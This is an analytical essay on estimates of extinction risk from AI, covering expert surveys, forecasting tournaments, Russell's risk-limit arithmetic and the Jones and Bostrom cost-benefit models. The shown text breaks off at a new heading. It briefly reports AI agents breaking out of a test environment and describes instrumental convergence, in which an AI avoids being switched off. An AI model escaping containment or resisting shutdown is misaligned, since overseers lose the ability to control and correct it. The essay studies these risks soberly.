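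Advocates often quote the group's 2022 survey of 738 researchers, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome. The median estimate was 5%, and a quarter of respondents answered zero. All of these numbers summarize widely differing estimates. They also come from experts in building AI, who have no particular training in forecasting or in how societies collapse.

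In 2025, Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts that helps explain the disagreement. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. That could mean that they haven't considered the case for concern, or that people who dismiss it don't learn its vocabulary.

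The newest figures come from people who work on AI risk professionally. In February 2026, 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question was not limited to AI, and one respondent attributed most of the probability to other effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war. Another put extinction itself below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The organisers had invited people because they worked on such dangers, so the high median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

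### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether argument would bring the two sides together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events in earlier tournaments, and the other 80 were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology or climate.

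Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the two groups worked together in mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's arguments. The institute paid for accuracy on questions that would be resolved soon. For the distant ones, it also asked participants to predict other forecasters' answers and rewarded accurate predictions.

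The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. These estimates are four to six times those for extinction, which gives some idea of how much a loose definition can inflate the estimated risk in Russell's comparison.

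Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Most participants ended up close to where they had begun, even though they had money at stake and access to each other's reasons. Individual forecasts were further apart than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, one in a million is about 1 in 80 million per year, close to the risk that Russell calls acceptable. Only someone about as sceptical as the most sceptical participants would think that AI already meets his limit.

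The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain the gap, since the groups had spent two months discussing them.

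### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The argument reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His post did not estimate the probability of this happening.

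Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more worried about extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Hubinger's estimate is much better defined than Amodei's because it specifies the death of all humans and a time period. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* cautions that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

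Hinton then told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, had long expected AI to take off gradually and safely, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He wrote that "most people could die" if humans permanently lost control of superintelligence. In 2023, he had given a similar outcome a 20% chance.

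Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, whereas a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July, and by September most Americans opposed having a data centre built nearby. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. Cascades can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the size of the audience isn't evidence of the size of the risk.

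Many journalists were unimpressed. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of executives ignoring warning signs and no projects that regulators could shut down. This is a fair objection to the charge that the companies are irresponsible, but a weaker one to Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed that claim under their own names.

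Others suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hubinger still worked there, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be unlikely to raise the share price. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications gaffe.

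### Whether anyone can know the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had already argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, because no species has ever been wiped out by machines it built and there is no obvious set of similar events to count instead. They also can't calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's orbit, because nobody has a good enough theory of how AI would develop and how societies would respond. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork that looks more exact than it is.

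People trust some forecasters' personal judgements because those forecasters have been right before, but some argue that a track record hardly helps with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster's estimates make that result only about two and a half times as likely as the first's do. Even 100 tests would not clearly show who was right, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested at all, because nobody would be alive to score them.

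Hinton largely agrees, telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but when Royle (2026) asked her for the odds in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, she said only that they were "not zero".

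*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* offers another version of the objection, arguing that forecasts are of little use to governments beyond about five years and that an estimate should start from humanity's base rate of extinction, which is zero. The base rate is a weak argument because every observer will find that their own species has not yet died out. Humanity's long survival also limits how high natural risks could be only because those risks were present throughout, which superintelligent AI was not. The limit on long-range forecasting is a better argument, though it also counts against confident claims that the risk is low.

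Some researchers try to make the guess more disciplined by breaking it into parts. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests asking about a series of better-defined events that could together lead to catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, lists four ways humanity could survive and notes that AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. A scientific barrier might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems are built anyway, they might have goals that spare us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

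Splitting the estimate into separate ways of avoiding doom makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If there are four ways out, and each has a 50% chance of saving humanity when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. It rises to 41% if each chance is 20%, and to 66% if each is 10%. These inputs are guesses, and a few hours of discussion could persuade most people to lower theirs from 50% to 20%.

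The probability of extinction also depends on how people respond to the risk, which makes it harder to estimate. Pichai thinks a high p(doom) would partly correct itself because humanity would act to reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that high numbers could become self-fulfilling if everyone takes them to mean that nothing can be done. They would rather have several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. This would suit Russell's argument, because he wants governments to impose strict requirements and the relevant estimate is therefore the risk if they don't. Hardly any of the famous estimates specify that condition.

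### The case that the risk is close to zero

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He told The Hub that people would have to build superintelligence deliberately, and that they won't build it if they find they can't make it safe. The September statements are evidence against this prediction of how companies will behave. Hubinger says that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence, and Coxon says that researchers who see the hazards keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

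Other sceptics doubt that the technology can get that far. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. He expects AI to speed up AI research with diminishing returns, because models that are superhuman at mathematics and software remain weak in intuition and creativity, and because people and organisations slow progress. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the real danger is a narrow class of AI agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools and few safety checks. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, and says the companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue.

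Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself, in a loop that makes its present limits irrelevant. Much of the spread in p(doom) comes from this disagreement, because someone who expects the loop to stall can dismiss extinction without explaining why humans would stay in control if it ran away.

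The 2026 International AI Safety Report judges that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Both camps can accept this because the estimates are about systems that do not exist yet.

### Why people use the numbers anyway

Employees of AI companies see models months before the public does, so their fear deserves some weight as evidence against the sceptics, especially when they have money to lose by expressing it. But people who expected AI to transform the world were more likely to join these companies, and they work with others who think the same. Lambert says that staff at the leading laboratories, above all Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He also concedes that they have predicted AI's capabilities better than he did.

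The other reply is that governments can't avoid the decision, because allowing development to continue is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough to be justified by the benefits. Refusing to estimate the probability leaves that assumption in place without anyone having to defend it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments can choose policies that are sensible whether the risk is large or tiny. This works well for measures that impose little burden, such as making companies report accidents. But the case for a measure as drastic as halting development depends heavily on whether the chance of extinction is 10% or one in a million.

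It may not matter whether the chance is 10% or 1%. Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable, as Fortune reported. A 1% chance is still a million times Russell's limit, before any adjustment for the time period. Russell's argument would therefore remain strong even if the estimate were much too high, although the factor of 50 million would not hold.

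Recent events have improved the worried side's record in forecasting AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two passed that level by July. Superforecasters also underestimated progress more than experts did in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

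Forecasting AI progress accurately does not show that the experts' 3% estimate for extinction is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because progress is only the first step. Extinction also requires that very capable systems pursue harmful ends or serve people who do, that every attempt to stop them fails, and that nobody survives. Someone can be right about benchmark scores and revenue for years without learning anything about those later steps. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no significant link between a participant's accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

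The superforecasters' mistake weakens one reason for their low estimate. Anyone who thought extinction by 2100 was unlikely because powerful AI was many decades away should now raise their estimate, but someone who expected powerful AI soon and trusted people to control it has no such reason to do so.

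## How the factor of 10 to 50 million is calculated

Russell's range comes from two divisions, if he used the inputs that he gave elsewhere that winter:

- A 10% chance of extinction divided by a limit of 1 in 100 million: 0.10 / 10⁻⁸ = 10 million.
- A 50% chance divided by the same limit: 0.50 / 10⁻⁸ = 50 million.

This calculation is a reconstruction, because Mint published the result without the numbers used to reach it. The best support for the reconstruction is Russell's on-stage interview with Kenneth Cukier of The Economist in Munich in January 2026. Russell compared an acceptable extinction risk of 1 in 100 million with the risk of about 1 in 10 that some chief executives acknowledge, and The New World reported the result as a factor of 10 million.

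The 50% appears in remarks he made to members of the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February, five days after New Delhi. He said that if companies succeed in building superintelligence, most experts put the chance of human extinction "somewhere between 10 and 50 percent". The quotation is from *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, an account by PauseAI, a campaign group whose chief executive spoke at the same meeting. His claim about "most experts" is doubtful, because the medians in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers were 5% and 10%, although that survey did not ask people to assume that anyone builds superintelligence.

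Estimates of 1% to 5%, divided by a limit of 1 in a billion, would also give 10 to 50 million, and Russell has mentioned 1 in a billion as a possible limit. But the estimates he quotes are nearly always 10% or more. *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit*, an unsigned summary of his remarks in New Delhi that week, reports that he cited public estimates of 10% to 20%, and 60% to 70% from some engineers. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, those would give factors of 10 to 20 million and 60 to 70 million, so the top of the range depends heavily on whom he chose to quote.

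The factor would be ten only if the risk were 1 in 10 million per year, and none of the people Russell cites thinks it is that low.

### A limit per year and a risk with no period

The division is flawed because Russell's limit is an annual probability, while 10% to 50% is a total. Dividing a total by a yearly rate gives a length of time, not a measure of how far the risk exceeds the limit. Dividing 0.10 by 10⁻⁸ per year gives 10 million years, which is roughly how long humanity could live with the permitted risk before the total reached 10%. The total would reach 50% after 69 million years.

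To get a real ratio, both numbers have to be annual. Let P be the total probability of extinction over T years, and h the annual probability, which for now is the same every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, so the chance of surviving all T years is (1 − h)^T. That has to equal 1 − P, which gives:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For a 10% risk over ten years, 0.9 to the power of one tenth is 0.9895, so h is about 1.05% per year. Dividing by 10⁻⁸ gives a factor of about 1 million. The same calculation for other periods gives these results:

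| Period of the estimate | Annual probability if the total is 10% | Factor | Annual probability if the total is 50% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 10 million | 50% | 50 million |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million | 6.7% | 6.7 million |
| 50 years | 0.21% | 210,000 | 1.4% | 1.4 million |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 | 0.69% | 690,000 |

Converting total risk to annual risk lowers the 50% figures by a slightly smaller factor than the 10% figures. If the annual risk is constant, the risk in a given year counts only if humanity has survived until then, so a 50% total requires more than five times the annual risk of a 10% total.

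Russell's range is therefore correct only if the risk estimate covers a single year. Over a century, it is too high by a factor of 70 to 95. This error affects the argument less than the number, because a technology 105,000 times over its safety limit would still face serious objections from any regulator.

### If the danger comes all at once

Russell can reasonably reply that the formula spreads the risk evenly over time, while hardly anyone who worries about AI expects that. They think that current systems can't end humanity, that the danger will rise steeply when someone first builds superintelligence, and that within a few years people will either have it under control or have lost. Averaging the risk over a century hides this peak, just as averaging a soldier's risk of death over a lifetime hides the danger of the war.

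If the whole risk falls within twelve months, the total probability is also the annual probability, so the factor of 10 to 50 million needs no conversion. The chance of extinction in the year superintelligence arrives would then be 10 to 50 million times what society allows in any one year. If the risk is spread over three years, the factor is about 3.5 million to 21 million. Shane Legg's estimate of 5% to 50%, one of the few that cover a single year, gives a factor of 5 to 50 million.

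Russell's wording in Brussels fits this reading, because the chance of extinction he gave there assumes that companies succeed in building superintelligence. Whether the calculation should make that assumption depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know how dangerous next year will be has to multiply the risk by the chance that superintelligence arrives next year. If that chance is 5%, a 10% risk becomes 0.5%, and the factor drops to 500,000. A regulator deciding whether a company may switch on a finished system can't reduce the risk this way, because the system already exists. Russell is mostly concerned with the regulator's decision. In Munich he argued that developers should have to show, before they deploy a product, that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold.

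However, he doesn't always describe the danger as brief. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview with Damian Whitworth of The Times, he compared living with superintelligence to boarding a plane that takes off and never lands, and said it "has to work perfectly for ever". If the danger lasts that long, some of the 10% to 50% risk falls in later decades, and the factor for the first year is lower than the one reported from New Delhi. How much lower depends on how quickly the danger fades, which nobody knows.

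One could also argue that a one-off gamble should have a one-off limit. A limit of 1 in 100 million per year permits a total risk of about one in a million over a century. If the arrival of superintelligence were allowed to carry all of that risk, and AI could then add no more for the rest of the century, the factor would be 100,000 to 500,000, about the same as averaging over the century would give. Using Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb would reduce the factor to between 33,000 and 170,000.

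### How much the inputs matter

Estimates that state a time period can be converted into a factor without assuming a period. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade gives a factor of more than 1 million. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, disagrees with Hubinger about where the danger lies and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He added that it "depends on what we do next", so policy could change his forecast.

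The table converts these two estimates and several lower ones, assuming about 75 years until 2100. Its last column uses a limit 100 times looser than Russell's, which is roughly the highest natural extinction risk that the fossil record makes plausible.

| Estimate | Annual probability | Factor with a limit of 1 in 100 million | Factor with a limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner: one in three in 10 years | 4% | 4 million | 40,000 |
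| Hubinger: over 10% in 10 years | over 1.05% | over 1 million | over 10,000 |
| Hinton: 10–20% in 30 years | 0.35–0.74% | 350,000–740,000 | 3,500–7,400 |
| Tournament's AI experts: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 40,000 | 400 |
| Tournament's superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Tournament's most sceptical forecasters: one in a million by 2100 | 0.0000013% | 1.3 | 0.013 |

The choice of inputs greatly changes the size of the factor but has much less effect on whether AI exceeds the limit. Using the median superforecaster's estimate instead of those of Russell's experts still gives a factor of about 5,000. For that estimate to be acceptable, the limit would have to be about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is 50 times looser than even the limit in the last column.

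To meet Russell's limit over a century, the total probability of extinction from AI would have to be about one in a million. It is hard to be that confident while giving any weight to experts who think the risk is much higher. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the probability is one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that the worried experts are right and it is 10%. Their overall probability is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the limit. To stay near the limit, they could give those experts at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

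A critic can object that, with a limit so low, a technology can fail because one thoughtful person has a small doubt about it, whether or not it is dangerous. Gene editing or a new kind of particle collider might fail for the same reason. This is a fair objection to anyone who would ban a technology based on such a calculation alone. The objection is weaker for AI than for a collider, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions without disaster. AI developers have no such reassurance, and some of them put the risk at 10%.

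### How Russell's figure changed

Russell gave several versions of the comparison over about three months. The limit stayed nearly the same, while the factor grew.

| Date | Occasion | Factor | Inputs that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Deposition in Musk v. Altman | None reported | Limit of 1 in 100 million per year |
| December 2025 | Interview with The Times | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.1% per year, with limits of 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (a guess) |
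| January 2026 | Munich | 10 million | 10%, with a limit of 1 in 100 million (reported) |
| 18 February 2026 | New Delhi | 10 to 50 million | 10% to 50%, with a limit of 1 in 100 million (a reconstruction) |

Russell gave the deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial, as an expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing Sam Altman and OpenAI over the company's turn towards profit. PC Gamer reported it in May 2026, during the trial, but Russell had given it five months earlier, before any of the reported factors. Two days after the deposition, he appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. Shortform's summary of the episode, *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), gives the limit as less than 1 in 100 million per year, though for "catastrophic outcomes", not only extinction.

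Russell gave a much lower figure in The Times, where he concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article quotes estimates of 10% to 25% from the heads of AI companies. Dividing those directly by his two limits would give between 10 million and 250 million, far more than he said.

His numbers do fit together if the estimated risk was 0.1% per year. Dividing that by 1 in 100 million gives 100,000, and dividing it by 1 in a billion gives 1 million. A risk of 0.1% per year adds up to about 10% over a century, so Russell may have spread the familiar 10% over 100 years and compared one annual probability with another. This is a guess. He might instead have divided 1% and 10% by his figure for a nuclear meltdown, 1 in 10 million, which gives the same two results, or he might have made a mistake.

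If the guess is right, the version in The Times was more careful, and the factor grew a hundredfold by January because Russell stopped spreading the 10% over a century. That change would not require new evidence about AI. The rise from 10 million to a range reaching 50 million in February requires only a higher upper estimate.

### Whose estimate it is

In the deposition, a lawyer asked Russell whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction. Russell said this was the right question but a very difficult one, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He mentioned a 25% estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and said he did not know its basis, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess from everything Acemoglu knew. He also could not say where the other widely quoted estimates came from.

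OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony, partly because he was citing probabilities he had not analysed himself. Musk's side then confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026), Gonzalez Rogers found him well qualified and allowed three of his four opinions, including one that AI poses substantial risks without further progress in controlling it. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if people did not address them adequately. She ruled that an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said, and that unsupported probabilities of extinction could unfairly prejudice a jury.

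Musk's lawyer tried to raise the subject of extinction again on 30 April, telling the judge that "we all could die because of AI", but she kept it from the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Russell took the stand on 4 May to describe the pressure on companies and countries to reach human-level AI first, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*.

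The judge was applying rules about evidence and did not find that the risk was low, but her ruling does show a real limitation of the comparison. Russell chose the acceptable level himself and took the estimated level from others, so the factor is how far AI would exceed the acceptable level if their estimates are right. The result is still awkward for the executives who gave some of those estimates, because they can hardly call their own figures alarmist.

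Russell's claim in the deposition was more modest and easier to defend. He said nothing the executives and other experts were saying gave any reason to believe the risk was anywhere close to 1 in 100 million per year. Converting their estimates to annual probabilities doesn't change that, and neither does loosening the limit a hundredfold.

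## Whether the benefits of AI justify a higher limit

Russell sets the same limit however much good AI might do, which is odd because people accept larger risks when they have more to gain. A patient with a failing heart may agree to an operation with a 5% chance of death, and would be foolish to wait until surgeons had cut the risk to 1 in 100 million. Britain's safety regulator, too, rules out only the largest risks regardless of their benefits. If advanced AI could make everyone rich or double the human lifespan, the acceptable chance of extinction might be far higher than Russell thinks.

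### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much higher a limit the benefits of AI justify. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. Each year of running it makes people richer, but richer people have more to lose by dying, so at some point it is best to stop.

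When to stop depends on how much people value extra consumption. Jones uses a standard utility function, which converts a person's yearly consumption, c, into a measure of well-being, u:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with death counted as zero. The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, a case economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, well-being cannot rise past a fixed ceiling, no matter how much people consume.

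Jones chooses ū to match the value that Americans place on their lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v < g

If AI brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction and 10% growth, society should stop pursuing AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. It is now worth 6 times as much.

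Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), people would have to be 55 times richer before v reached 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the total chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start under any of the three values of γ, because 2% times 6 is already more than 10%.

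Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". In a second version of the model, he instead treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start and calculates the highest risk worth taking. The table shows his results, including the extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
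|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The first row is implausible because it implies that, with γ at 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption, a conclusion Jones himself finds unappealing. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption would raise the average American's well-being only from 6 to the maximum of 7 on Jones's scale. Wealth alone therefore justifies a risk of perhaps 2% to 7%, below the 10% to 50% that Russell quotes.

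The case for taking the risk is much stronger if AI improves medicine. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 years to 200, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. The people in the model also don't care whether cancer or AI kills them, so they will accept more risk from AI in exchange for less risk from disease. If life expectancy doubles, even cautious people should accept a risk of more than 25%, which is about as high as Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that things go really badly.

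### What it is worth to avoid the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), applies the same reasoning to safety spending. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that a 1% risk spread over two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

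The same cost-benefit arithmetic suggests that Russell's limit is much too strict. A 1 in 100 million chance of losing a life worth $10 million has an expected cost of ten cents. If only people now alive count, an AI system worth more than ten cents a year to each of them would justify exceeding his limit, and almost any useful technology is worth that much. But at a risk of 1% a year, the system would have to be worth $100,000 a year to every American, which suggests that the risks AI executives describe are much too high for anything their products do today.

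### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, surprised many people by arguing for accepting a considerable risk of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and cites Russell among those who use it. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously.

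Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

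This is true for any risk below 97%. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the break-even risk is 33%.

Besides launching AI immediately or never, people could delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 10% today, and research would reduce it to 3% in two years, 1% in ten years and 1 in 100 million in fifty. During the wait, people have a 1 in 40 chance each year of dying from something else. The table shows how many more years someone alive today could expect to live, on average.

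| Choice | Risk at launch | Expected years if AI extends life to 1,400 years | Expected years if AI extends life to 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None | 40 | 40 |
| Launch now | 10% | 1,260 | 54 |
| Wait 2 years | 3% | 1,294 | 57 |
| Wait 10 years | 1% | 1,088 | 55 |
| Wait 50 years | 1 in 100 million | 430 | 46 |

With a ten-year wait, 77.9% of people survive until the launch, and the average person lives 8.8 of the ten years. The survivors have a 99% chance of living another 1,400 years, so the expected total is 8.8 + 0.779 × 0.99 × 1,400, or about 1,088 years.

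A short wait is best in both columns. Waiting for Russell's limit is much worse for people now alive, because 71% of them would die before it was reached. Once the risk is below about 2.4%, waiting even one more year can't help them, because more of them would die of other causes in that year than eliminating the remaining risk would save.

Bostrom's more elaborate models lead to similar advice. In one of them, people value distant years less, extra years gradually lose their value, and life after the launch is twice as good. The lowest risk at which launching is best is 0.6%, and only if safety research removes 99% of the remaining danger every year. Even 0.6% is 600,000 times Russell's limit if the danger falls within one year. In practice, Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly, then perhaps pausing before deployment for months or a few years, when researchers can test the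 actual system.

The very high figures depend on the 1,400 years. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the break-even risk drops from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also accepts that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would make a long delay more attractive. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one part of a more complicated moral position.

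### Future generations

Leaving out future generations makes an enormous difference, as Bostrom's earlier work shows. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical response to Bostrom's paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. One millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, which is Russell's limit. On that view, a single year at the limit is at least as bad as 100 million deaths.

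This reply would support Russell's limit, and probably a far lower one, but it would also justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on this argument. They prefer standard cost-benefit analysis, which they think already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

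Future people might also benefit from an earlier launch if superintelligence could prevent other disasters. Suppose nuclear war and engineered pandemics together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, and AI would end this danger. Once the risk from AI itself is 1 in 10,000, waiting another year to reduce it further adds ten times as much risk as it could remove. In this calculation, Russell's limit makes sense only if the risk of extinction from other causes is extremely low. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

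Jones also found that if AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. This result compares using AI with never using it. If people could build the same technology safely a century later, most of those generations would live longer anyway.

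Most people probably care about their descendants without regarding them as more important than everyone alive. One commenter on LessWrong modeled a moderate version of this attitude by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. If people gave up half their life expectancy, they would wait about 38 years, until the risk was around 0.35%. Moderate concern for the future thus supports a limit far below today's risk estimates, but still hundreds of thousands of times Russell's.

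### Consent and who gains

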